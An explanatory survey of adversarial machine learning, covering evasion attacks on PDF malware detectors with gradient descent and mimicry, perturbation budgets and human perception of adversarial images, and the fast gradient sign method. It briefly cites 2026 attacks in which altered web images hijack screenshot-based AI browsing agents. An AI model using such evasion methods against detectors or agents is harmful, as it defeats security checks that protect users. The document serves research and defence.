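The word "targeted" has two meanings in research on attacks. In a taxonomy that security researchers developed from 2006, a targeted attack concerns a particular input or victim. In most work on images, a targeted attack aims at a particular wrong label, as when Szegedy and colleagues tried to get images classified as "ostrich". Biggio and Roli call the second kind "error-specific" to avoid confusion.

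### The smallest change or the most confident mistake

Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and minimized the size of the change. Biggio and colleagues fix the largest allowed change and minimize the classifier's score g, which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones:

minimize g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

The two groups thus swapped the objective and the constraint. Biggio et al. sought the lowest possible score, even though any negative score would do, because a designer can easily catch a file that scores just below the threshold by lowering the threshold. Suppose a detector flags every file with a score of 0 or more. A malicious file starts at 1.0, and each keyword the attacker adds lowers its score by 0.3. An attacker who makes the smallest change that works adds four keywords, which brings the score to −0.2. An attacker limited to ten keywords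 uses them all and gets −2.0. If the designer lowers the threshold to −0.3, the detector catches the first file but not the second. To catch both, the designer would have to flag everything down to −2.0, probably including many legitimate files.

A low score also leaves room for error when the attacker has only a surrogate. Biggio and Roli therefore regard the belief that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed as the main misconception about evasion. They accept, however, that minimal perturbations are the right tool for studying how sensitive a network is.

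But the smallest-change definition didn't come from deep learning. Minimum cost camouflage (2004) and Lowd and Meek's "minimal adversarial cost" (2005) both use it. Later security work also uses it. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) defines an evasion attack as the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and its basic attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

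### Descent, and what mimicry adds

Biggio and colleagues solve their problem by gradient descent, starting from the original malicious input. Each round goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective at the current point, and keep only its direction.
2. Move one step of fixed length in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is farther than d_max from the original, bring it back to the edge of the allowed region.
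4. Stop if the step has lowered the objective by less than some small amount. Otherwise start another round.

The paper's stopping rule has its subtraction reversed, so taken literally it would end the search after the first step that helped. Some features, such as the number of times a keyword appears in a file, can change only by whole numbers. For these, the attack picks the allowed change that best aligns with the downhill direction.

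For a linear classifier, whose gradient never changes, this is all the attacker needs. With a curved score the descent can go astray, even in one dimension. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with one malicious training example at 0 and one legitimate example at 5, and the score is

g(x) = e^(−x²) − e^(−(x−5)²).

The score is close to 1 at the malicious example, 0, and close to −1 at the legitimate example, 5. If an attacker starts at −0.5, where the score is 0.78, gradient descent moves the input left, away from the legitimate example. The score keeps falling in that direction but never drops below zero. By −3 it is about 0.0001 and the slope is almost flat. The classifier still labels the input malicious, although the input now resembles neither example.

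To prevent this, Biggio and colleagues add a second term to the objective:

minimize g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ that the attacker has collected. The function k is a bump that peaks at each sample and falls off with distance, h sets the bump's width, and λ sets the term's weight. The sum is large where legitimate samples are dense, so subtracting it draws the search towards them. Biggio and colleagues call this term the mimicry component. In the one-dimensional example, a strong enough pull moves the search right, past 0 to around 5, where the score is about −1.

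Mimicry also helps an attacker who has only a surrogate. Training does little to constrain a classifier's score in regions with no data, so the surrogate and the target may well disagree there. They are more likely to agree among legitimate samples. But mimicry takes a longer route, which may require more changes than the budget allows.

### A "3" that becomes a "7"

Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on a single handwritten digit. They trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST digits to tell 3s from 7s, treating "3" as the malicious class, and started from a 3 that it classified correctly. They changed the image by 10 grey levels in total at each step, for up to 500 steps. Without mimicry, the score fell quickly and the SVM labelled the image "7", although it looked only faintly like one. With mimicry, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and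 a 7.

Biggio et al. weren't trying to hide their changes to the images, and mimicry doesn't suit images well. The more a 3 looks like a 7, the less clear it is that "3" is still the correct answer. Malware doesn't have this problem, because a malicious PDF that resembles a legitimate one in every feature the detector measures is still malicious.

### Malicious PDF files

The main experiment used 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 benign ones from the web. Biggio and colleagues represented each file by its counts of about 100 keywords, which mark the kinds of object inside it. They split the files at random into a training set and a test set of 500 each, and averaged the results over five splits. The attacker could only add keywords, up to 50. The team set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files, then measured the share of malicious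 files the classifier missed. Each test set had about 250 benign files, so 0.5% is roughly one file, and the thresholds depend on very few examples.

The linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The attack raised the count of the keyword with the most useful weight, usually /Linearized, until it reached the cap of 100 that the team had set for every count, then moved to the next keyword. Adding keywords also got malicious files past SVMs with an RBF kernel, though this took somewhat more additions.

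Limiting the attacker's knowledge hardly protected the classifiers. The attacker trained surrogates on 100 samples, a fifth as many as the target had, and attacks computed on these surrogates succeeded only slightly less often than attacks computed on the target itself. In this experiment the attacker labelled the samples by querying the target, but the true labels worked about as well because the target had classified nearly all the samples correctly.

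Without the mimicry term, neural networks seemed much more robust than either kind of SVM, because a very confident network has a nearly zero gradient, which stopped the descent after a few steps for most malicious files. The mimicry term has its own gradient, so adding it let the descent continue, and many more files evaded detection. It also made the attack significantly more successful against an RBF SVM with γ = 1. As expected, it made the attack less successful against the linear SVM, where it only diverted the descent from a more direct path.

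So the networks had seemed robust because the attack was weak, much as the RBF detector had a few months earlier. Han and Rubinstein later studied the same effect in detail. On a toy problem with two features, they trained two RBF SVMs that both classified every test point correctly. With γ = 100, gradient descent moved their example points across the boundary. With γ = 10,000, the points moved away from the boundary or took far more steps to reach it. On handwritten digits and spam, a small decrease in γ could sharply raise the attack's success rate.

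Han and Rubinstein conclude that a carefully chosen γ makes an SVM more robust to gradient descent without reducing accuracy. This is true as worded, but their descent had no mimicry term and a limit of 30 steps, and a determined attacker could add the term or take more steps. They also propose a different attack, for classifiers with more than two classes, that succeeds more often than plain descent. Several later defences for image classifiers also looked strong because of misleading gradients.

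In the PDF experiment, the attack produces a list of keyword counts, and someone still has to make a working file with those counts. Biggio and colleagues consider this easy for their features, because the format lets anyone append material to an existing document, but they say it can be hard for other features, such as counts of short byte sequences.

Šrndić and Laskov applied the approach to a real detector, PDFrate, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014). PDFrate's accuracy dropped substantially even under simple attacks. Its designers had proposed a defence against evasion, but it worked only against the exact attack they had anticipated. The 2004 spam filter had depended on a similar assumption.

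### Security evaluation curves

A single success rate means little unless the reader knows how much the attacker could change. Biggio and colleagues therefore plotted the share of malicious files that each classifier missed against the number of keywords the attacker could add, from 0 to 50. Biggio and Roli call such a plot a security evaluation curve. It starts at the ordinary test result, with no changes, and shows whether performance falls gradually or sharply as the attacker is allowed to change more. Two such curves can cross, since a classifier that is slightly better on unaltered inputs may be much worse once the attacker can make even modest changes, as the earlier example of the two Hotmail filters suggests.

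Biggio and Roli show curves for the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. A deep network turns each camera image into a list of features, and an SVM uses them to recognize 28 objects such as cups and detergent bottles. They compared ordinary SVMs with a version that rejects any input whose features are far from those of all the training examples. The rejection rule helped against small perturbations, though it also caused some extra errors when there was no attack. It failed against larger perturbations, which could make the features of a detergent bottle indistinguishable from those of a cup, although the picture still looked nothing like a cup. Testing only at one small perturbation budget would have made the defence look successful.

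Biggio and Roli argue that minimal perturbations can't provide this information and support guarantees only against an average level of change. That is a fair objection to the averages that Szegedy and colleagues reported. An average distortion of 10 might mean that every input needs 10, or that half need 1 and half need 19. But the objection doesn't apply to the smallest-change definition itself. If we know the smallest successful change for every input, the share of inputs for which it is at most d is the height of the curve at d. With exact searches and a fixed threshold, both definitions therefore produce the same curve. The maximum-confidence attack also gives the score that the attacker can reach at each budget, which shows how far a designer would have to move the threshold.

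Neither kind of search is exact for a nonlinear classifier, so a curve shows only what one attack achieved. Biggio and Roli overstate this when they write that a curve "ensures" that performance won't fall by more than a certain amount within a given budget. Read that way, the neural networks' curve without mimicry would have given a false assurance.

### Who was first

Biggio and colleagues published their paper in 2013 at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, and Szegedy and colleagues released theirs the same year. Biggio and Roli describe the two papers as parallel discoveries that started from different premises. They add that Szegedy and colleagues had expected a classifier to change an image's label only if the object or its background visibly changed.

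Szegedy and colleagues' paper became far better known, and many later authors dated adversarial machine learning from 2014, when the paper appeared at a peer-reviewed conference. Biggio and Roli object strongly to that date. They trace the field to the spam papers of 2004 and 2005, and cite even earlier work on fooling fingerprint readers with fake fingers, a 2007 workshop on the subject, and an annual one that reached its tenth edition in 2017. They also argue that deep-learning researchers rediscovered several techniques the security community already had, including surrogate models, repeated gradient steps within a budget, and high-confidence attacks.

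Biggio and Roli are parties to this dispute, but the record supports their main point. Dalvi and colleagues had already defined an attacker, a cost for each change and the best disguise in 2004. Biggio and colleagues also say that a 2002 technique for interpreting kernel classifiers inspired their gradient method. But some of Biggio and Roli's claims about their own paper are too strong. They write that it contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, but its digit experiment attacked a linear SVM, and its nonlinear classifiers were all PDF detectors.

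The earlier work on spam and malware also lacked the other 2013 paper's surprising finding that the best image classifiers of the day would mislabel ordinary photographs after changes people can hardly see. Evasion researchers had no reason to look for this, because a spammer can add 30 irrelevant words in full view of the reader, provided the reader still gets the sales pitch.

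## What "imperceptible" means

The adversarial photographs surprised people because the changes were so hard to see. Szegedy and colleagues call them imperceptible, and they rely on this when they conclude that the network is at fault. They write that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image", so if the network's answer changes, the new answer must be wrong. Written out in full, the argument runs:

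1. People can't see a change whose norm is small enough.
2. A change that people can't see leaves the correct label as it was.
3. So if a classifier labels the original correctly and gives the altered image another label, it has made an error.

Researchers save a lot of work by assuming that small changes to an image are invisible and don't alter what it shows. A program can then alter thousands of images, keep each change within a size limit, copy the labels from the originals and count any different answer as a mistake, without anyone looking at the pictures. But if small changes are sometimes visible, or sometimes alter what a picture shows, the program may count some answers as mistakes when they aren't.

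### Where norms and eyes disagree

Nobody would notice if a photograph were shifted one pixel to the left, but every pixel would take its neighbour's value, and at a sharp edge the value may change by most of the range. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measures this effect in two 32 by 32 colour photographs that earlier researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. Both look much the same as before, but a network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the largest by at least 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale. The Euclidean distance from the original was at least 15.8, out of a possible 55.4.

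This doesn't refute the argument, which depends only on small changes being invisible. But a small perturbation budget excludes many changes that nobody would notice, so a classifier that withstands every change within the budget may still fail on a slightly rotated picture.

The argument is weaker still if people can see a change with a small norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) suggests that removing a few important edges from an image is one way to make such a change. Sharif and colleagues tested the idea on 399 people, who each labelled 25 small images by choosing from ten categories. Some people saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool a network, and others saw images altered by a similar amount to fool both the network and people. Nobody saw two versions of the same image. The table gives the share of correct labels.

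| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5% of pixels on average (MNIST digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 norm of 6 (32 × 32 photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity norm of 0.1 (32 × 32 photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team altered the digits in the last column by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average, which is enough to close a loop or erase a stroke.

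These limits are generous. On an image of this size, an L2 norm of 6 is an RMS distortion of about 28 grey levels, and an L-infinity norm of 0.1 is about 25 levels. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people within tighter limits. They also measured how people labelled the images, not whether they could see the changes. Someone who calls an altered 3 an 8 has certainly seen something different, but someone who still calls it a 3 may also have noticed the change.

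Visibility also depends on where in the picture a change falls. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, points out that detailed textures may hide larger changes than smooth areas do. Noise of five grey levels has the same norm on gravel as on a clear sky, but people are much more likely to see it in the sky. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) notes that a small change in pixel values can look larger in dark regions. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the L-infinity norm "reasonable but arbitrary" because people also respond to how many pixels have changed.

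Other norms don't solve the problem. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes an experiment on image changes that people could only just notice. If a norm matched human vision, all those changes would have about the same size under it, but this wasn't true of any norm tested. The 3-norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute pixel changes, came closest, and even its values varied a good deal.

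Researchers have also tried measures designed to reflect human perception. Structural similarity (SSIM) is 1 for identical images and lower for different ones. Sharif and colleagues swapped the face in a portrait for another actor's and got an SSIM of 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for the original portrait with random noise added. The slightly rotated horse scored only 0.36. LPIPS, a newer measure, uses a neural network to compare two images, and in the human study in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) it matched what people noticed fairly well. But a measure based on a neural network may also be open to attack, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) investigates whether imperceptible changes can reverse its results.

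### Budgets in grey levels

Perturbation budgets vary widely in this research. The table converts some of them to grey levels out of 255, including two from recent attacks on AI agents that browse the web using screenshots. The attack in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) alters a single image on a page. The attack in *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) alters a region of 700 by 500 pixels.

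| Study | What changes | Measure | Grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Photograph, for GoogLeNet | L-infinity | 1 |
| Szegedy and colleagues | Photographs, for AlexNet | RMS | 1.7 |
| Szegedy and colleagues | MNIST digits | RMS | 15–36 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | MNIST digits | L-infinity | 64 |
| Han and colleagues | One image on a web page | L-infinity | 16 |
| Liu and colleagues | A region of a web page | L-infinity | 32 |

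The RMS and L-infinity figures are not directly comparable. The AlexNet average of 1.7 levels is an RMS figure and can include a few much larger changes. If every value moved by 16 levels, the most an L-infinity limit of 16 allows, the RMS distortion would also be 16, nearly ten times the AlexNet figure.

Goodfellow and colleagues put the GoogLeNet change at a single grey level. Elsayed and colleagues put it at less than the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit file can store. "Imperceptible" is a fair description of a change of either size.

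The word "imperceptible" is probably fair for AlexNet too, where the peak signal-to-noise ratio averages about 44 decibels. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* cites an earlier finding that people see no change above 40 decibels, or an RMS distortion below about 2.5 levels. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked people to spot altered images. People almost always missed the smallest changes but found larger ones, apparently of 4 and 8 levels, somewhat consistently.

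On the plain black background of the digit images, speckle of 15 levels should be visible to anyone who looks, and speckle of 64 levels certainly is. Goodfellow and colleagues defend their 64-level budget on the ground that people can still read the digits without difficulty, but people can read a digit and still see the speckle.

At 16 levels, visibility depends on the attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents an attack on models that take images and text and produce text. In one test, participants saw 50 images, half of them altered, and tried to identify the altered ones. They spotted 42% of the altered images at 16 levels and 27.4% at 8. These rates mean little without the share of clean images that participants wrongly flagged, which was higher at 8 levels than at 16.

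In a second test, ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all with an L-infinity limit of 16 levels. The experimenters told them that exactly half the images were altered, although all were, and asked them to pick the 20 most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These percentages are not detection rates, because everyone had to pick exactly half the images and may have noticed changes in others. The comparison shows that attacks with the same L-infinity limit can differ greatly in how visible they are.

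Thirty-two levels is hard to call imperceptible. Elsayed and colleagues chose that size for an experiment because people would notice it. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* describes 3 levels as virtually imperceptible and exaggerates the noise to 30 levels in a picture so that readers can see it. Liu and colleagues do describe their altered region as visible content. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, does not call any of its three budgets (8, 16 and 32 levels) "imperceptible".

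Some researchers have dropped norm limits and tried to make altered images that look natural, and they have often claimed that the changes are imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (2025) tested this with more than 30,000 ratings from people recruited online, who could easily tell the altered images from authentic ones. The attacks that fooled models most often were not the hardest for people to detect.

### Perturbations that sway people

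For most photographs, the correct label is whatever people say the picture shows, so a change that nobody can see should not affect it. A gradual fade is an exception. If someone fades a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog in 255 equal steps, no pixel value changes by more than one grey level per step. Nobody could see any single step, but the last picture shows a dog. Either one of the steps changed the correct label, or some of the pictures in between don't have one.

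Goodfellow and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their claim to "well-separated classes". That seems reasonable, because a clear picture of a cat is many steps away from any image whose class is in doubt.

Perturbations made to fool networks might also push people towards the wrong label. Elsayed and colleagues tested this on 38 people. They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blurring at the edges of human vision, then altered photographs by 32 grey levels to fool all ten networks at once. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and the viewer pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

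An altered picture might cause errors merely because the noise degrades it. As a control, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps the amount and texture of the noise but destroys its match with the image. In two networks held back for testing, the flipped perturbations changed the answer on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the upright ones fooled the networks 57–89% of the time. People also made more errors with the upright version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points, in what appears to be the same experiment.

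In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, viewers might see an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the target label more than half the time, so the perturbations carried some information about the wrong class that people could use.

The effect depended on a brief glimpse and a visible change. People who could look for as long as they liked generally still gave the original label. When Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, people got 13.5% of the altered images wrong, against 8.9% of the controls, but the researchers think such a large perturbation may work partly by hiding useful parts of the animal.

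They therefore designed experiments with smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels, and gave participants unlimited time. Each participant saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Nearly 400 people took part in each of the three main experiments.

- In one, the photograph already showed the animal or object in question. The team had altered one version to look more like it to a network and the other to look less like it. People sided with the network about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance.
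- In another, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. The bias was 5 to 7 points.
- In the third, the two versions had perturbations towards different wrong classes, and the question alternated between those classes. The bias was again 5 to 7 points. People's choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the more distorted image.

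Even perturbations of 2 levels reliably biased people's choices. In the third experiment, people chose the answer the perturbation favored on 52% of trials at that size, the rate expected if they guessed on 96 trials out of 100 and saw something useful on the other four. A network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose that answer on 85.3% of trials.

The effect was weak. When participants labelled single images in the ordinary way, they made relatively few errors, even with perturbations of 16 levels. To detect the effect, the experiments had to use a forced choice between near-identical pictures, sometimes with a question that the researchers themselves call seemingly nonsensical.

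The findings count more against the claim that small changes are invisible than against the claim that invisible changes preserve the label. Most people would probably say they can't see a change of 2 levels, yet it can nudge their choices. "Imperceptible" can mean either that nobody notices a change or that it has no effect on anyone's perception, and these are different claims.

The argument requires only that small changes preserve the correct label, whether or not anyone can see them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) treats norms as a way to carry a label over from an image to its neighbours, and notes that some norms do this better than others. One 7 and one 9 in MNIST are only 3.21 apart in Euclidean distance, while changing every pixel by 0.25 moves an image a distance of 7 and leaves the digit readable. A Euclidean limit large enough to allow that noise would therefore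 also allow the 7 to become the 9. An L-infinity limit of 0.25, which caps the change to each pixel, allows the noise but rules out turning the 7 into the 9, because at least one pixel differs between them by 0.996.

Whether a changed image still fits its original label depends on the kind of image. Elsayed and colleagues found that changes of 32 levels generally leave a large photograph's label intact for someone with time to look. Smaller changes can affect what people see in tiny photographs. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms* shows people failing at about 25 levels when the changes are designed to fool them. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that, on one set of small photographs, attacks of only 8 levels "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well as what the model answered. This report rests on its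 authors' own impressions, not a study with participants, but if they are right, some of the attacks counted as successful in standard tests did not cause the model to make an error.

### Attackers who don't need to hide

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues objected that real attackers seldom need their changes to be invisible. The spammers of 2004, for example, did not. Attackers often don't have to start from a particular image and stay close to it, so they can use any input that works.

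A personal essay, Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, similarly calls the focus on norms "a kind of streetlight error", after the man who looks for his key under the streetlight because he can see there. An attacker can also try ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which takes about ten tries if a classifier misreads one photograph in ten.

One reply is that people are often watching. Sharif and colleagues give the example of someone wearing a disguise at an airport. If the guards recognize the disguise, they can stop the wearer whatever the face-recognition system decides. But the disguise only has to look unremarkable, however much it changes the wearer's face, because the guards have never seen that face without it. Sharif and colleagues say that this kind of inconspicuousness needs its own experiments. Tests in which people know that some images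 are altered are stricter than the scrutiny most attackers would face.

The same goes for a product photograph on a shopping site. Shoppers and staff may see the altered version, but they have nothing to compare it with. And if an agent is doing the shopping, its user may not be looking at the screen.

Small budgets are also useful for testing classifiers when the attacker doesn't need to hide the change. According to *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), a norm limit represents either what people would detect or an arbitrary cap on the attacker's abilities. Even an arbitrary cap can reveal a weakness, because a classifier that fails within a small budget will also fail within any larger budget that includes it. But a classifier that passes may still fail against an attacker who rotates the image, puts a sticker on it or chooses a different image.

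The objection is therefore a good reason not to equate robustness to tiny changes with security, but the errors are still real. Whether attackers "seldom" need to hide depends on who is watching in each application, which perception experiments can't determine.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Elsayed and colleagues call it a common misunderstanding to define adversarial examples as imperceptible. Under that definition, nobody could make one for people, since anything that changed a person's answer would have to change what the person perceived. They quote a 2017 definition by Goodfellow and others, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. This is broader than the definition that requires an altered input with an unchanged correct answer.

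A visible sticker, or a patch of altered pixels in one corner of a photograph, counts as an adversarial example under both definitions as long as the main object is still recognizable. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered images with clean ones. They spotted an ordinary patch 94.5% of the time and a specially blended one only 4.2% of the time, but both kinds are adversarial examples. A patch is harder to classify if it resembles the object that the network reports. Elsayed and colleagues discuss a well-known patch that makes networks label images "toaster" and has features that look toaster-like to people. If it looked enough like a toaster, that label would no longer be plainly wrong.

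A meaningless image that a network classifies with confidence counts only under the broader definition, because nobody has altered a picture that had a correct label. Such images are easy to make. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network trained on MNIST digits. The network gave one of the digits a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those. It had no "none of these" option, but it could have spread its probability evenly over the ten digits.

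Researchers disagree about whether such images are meaningless to people. In one experiment in Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), people chose among 48 labels for strange images that networks had classified confidently, and about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and found that the average person agreed with the network on only about 10% of the images, where chance is 2%. None of the 335 participants agreed on half of them. A few of the images, such as one of a chain-link fence, did look like their labels. Dujmović and colleagues then ran a test with four labels to choose from, all sharing some obvious feature with the image. An orange curve that the network called a volcano, for example, could also be a lighter,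 a missile or a table lamp. Agreement in this test was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Images can also be meaningful without having an original. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels was right. The classifiers had all been trained to withstand changes of up to 4 grey levels. Each agreed with people about half the time on the pictures made to split it from another, but the average had to be 50% because every human answer matched exactly one of the two classifiers. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Many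 of the classifiers' answers were clear mistakes, on pictures that were designed to provoke mistakes but contained no perturbation.

Under either definition, an error caused by random noise is not an adversarial example unless someone chose the noise to cause it. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the training digits, the error rate of their first linear classifier rose from 6.7% to 15.6%, but nobody had chosen the noise to cause those errors. If someone tried a thousand random patterns on one digit and kept the one that fooled the classifier, the result would be an adversarial example, even if someone else had produced an identical image by accident.

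## The linear explanation and the gradient sign method

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for a puzzle left by Szegedy and colleagues: why a network that copes with heavy random noise fails on a change too faint to see. They argued that networks are too linear, and that any linear classifier with enough inputs has the same weakness. Another guess was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, so that their scores change sharply between one training example and the next. That is hard to reconcile with the 2013 results, in which plain linear classifiers also failed. The linear argument needs only simple arithmetic, and it led Goodfellow and colleagues to an attack that computes a single gradient.

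### Many small changes that add up

Adding a perturbation r to an image x changes a linear classifier's score, w·x + b, by w·r, the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by that pixel's weight.

Suppose the attacker has an L-infinity budget of ε, so every pixel value can change by up to ε at once. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to each value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each value with a negative weight. The perturbation is then r = ε·sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1. This makes every term in the sum positive, and the score rises by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, as MIT's *lecture 11* also derives. If there are n weights with an average magnitude of m, the rise is εmn.

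The budget ε stays the same regardless of the number of pixel values, but the sum has one term for each value. With 150,528 values in a colour image, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.007, each value contributes only 0.00007, but together they shift the score by about 10.5.

Whether 10.5 is a lot depends on the scores that ordinary images get. If the signs of the weights had nothing to do with the picture, and a typical pixel value were 0.5, the whole picture would contribute a score of about 1.9 in one direction or the other. A pattern 70 times fainter than the picture would then count for more than five times as much. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", since the classifier responds to the faint signal that matches its weights and almost ignores the strong one that doesn't. (Training does align the weights with real images to some extent, so the contrast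 in practice is less stark.)

The best perturbation depends on the norm used to measure its size. The two-pixel classifier from earlier, with the score 3x₁ − x₂ − 1, gives 0.10 at the point (0.40, 0.10). Under the L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, an attacker should change only the first pixel, because it has the larger weight. Lowering it by 0.033 reaches the boundary. Under the L2 norm, the best change is the one worked out earlier, which lowers the first pixel by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.01. The L-infinity norm counts only the largest change to any pixel, so the attacker should change both, lowering the first and raising the second by 0.025. This is why the attack on the linear PDF detector kept adding one keyword, while an L-infinity attack on a photograph covers the whole image in faint speckle.

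Goodfellow and colleagues say the effect can grow in proportion to n, which is true if the weights stay the same size as the image grows. But Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) that the weights usually get smaller. Programmers normally start training with weights of typical size 1/√n, which keeps signals from growing or shrinking too much from layer to layer. For 150,528 inputs that is about 0.0026 rather than 0.01, and the shift is about 2.7. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the shift is about 0.2. Going from digits to photographs therefore multiplies the effect by about 14, the square root of the increase in size, rather than by 192 as the original argument implies.

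Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this square-root growth for a wide class of untrained networks, then tested whether it persists after training. They enlarged 32-by-32-pixel photographs to sizes up to 256 by 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a network at each size. Enlarging the photographs added no information, and the networks were equally accurate at every size. But the L1 norm of the input gradient and the networks' vulnerability still grew with the square root of the number of inputs, unless the team penalized large gradients heavily during training. These results support a weaker version of the dimension argument.

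### Why random noise is a poor attack

Suppose the image, weights and budget stay the same, but a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change. About half the terms in the sum then raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift is 0.00007 times the square root of 150,528, or about 0.03. That is 388 times smaller than 10.5, although every pixel has changed by as much as before.

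Trying many random patterns hardly helps. Even a shift of 0.27, a fortieth of what the matched signs achieve, would be ten times the typical random shift and would not turn up in billions of tries. Stronger noise doesn't work either. To match the shift of 10.5, it would have to change each value by about 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and half the time it would push the score the wrong way. The factor of 388 assumes that all the weights are the same size, and it is smaller if a few large weights dominate.

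*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a similar example with 2,500 inputs, where a linear classifier withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the analysis to nonlinear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*. They proved that with n inputs, random noise must be roughly √n times as large as the smallest adversarial change to change the classifier's output, provided the decision boundary is nearly flat.

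Fawzi and colleagues also considered partly random attacks, in which the attacker picks m random patterns and can only add those together, in any amounts. The smallest perturbation that changes the label is about √(n/m) times as large as it would be without this restriction, where n is the number of values in the image. With 1,500 patterns for a photograph of 150,528 values, about 1% of the dimensions, the factor is only 10, and a perturbation ten times the smallest may still be hard to see. They tested the formula on networks for digits and photographs, using 1,000 images for each, and the average results were within 10% of the prediction. In one demonstration, they built the perturbation entirely from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", written faintly across the picture at various sizes and positions, and it changed the label.

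For fully random noise, the only evidence is one photograph of a cauliflower that a network classified as an artichoke once the noise was plainly visible. Still, the formula's accuracy is some of the better evidence that networks behave almost linearly near these images, because the formula would have failed if the boundaries there curved sharply.

### From linear classifiers to networks

Goodfellow and colleagues expected networks to behave almost linearly because designers aim for this. Training by gradient descent is easiest when a unit's output rises steadily with its input, so popular units are linear over long stretches. The most common, the rectified linear unit, sets negative numbers to zero and has two straight pieces, while the maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. A network built only from such units is exactly linear in its pixels until some unit switches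 pieces. Older units flatten out at the extremes, but designers tune the network to keep them mostly in the steep, nearly linear middle part.

If the loss is nearly a straight slope around an image, the input gradient can stand in for the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' *fast gradient sign method* uses the perturbation

r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ the network's fixed weights, x the image and y its correct label. Every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one gradient, whereas the 2013 search solved a whole optimization problem repeatedly for each image. Only the signs matter, so a very small gradient works as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to zero.

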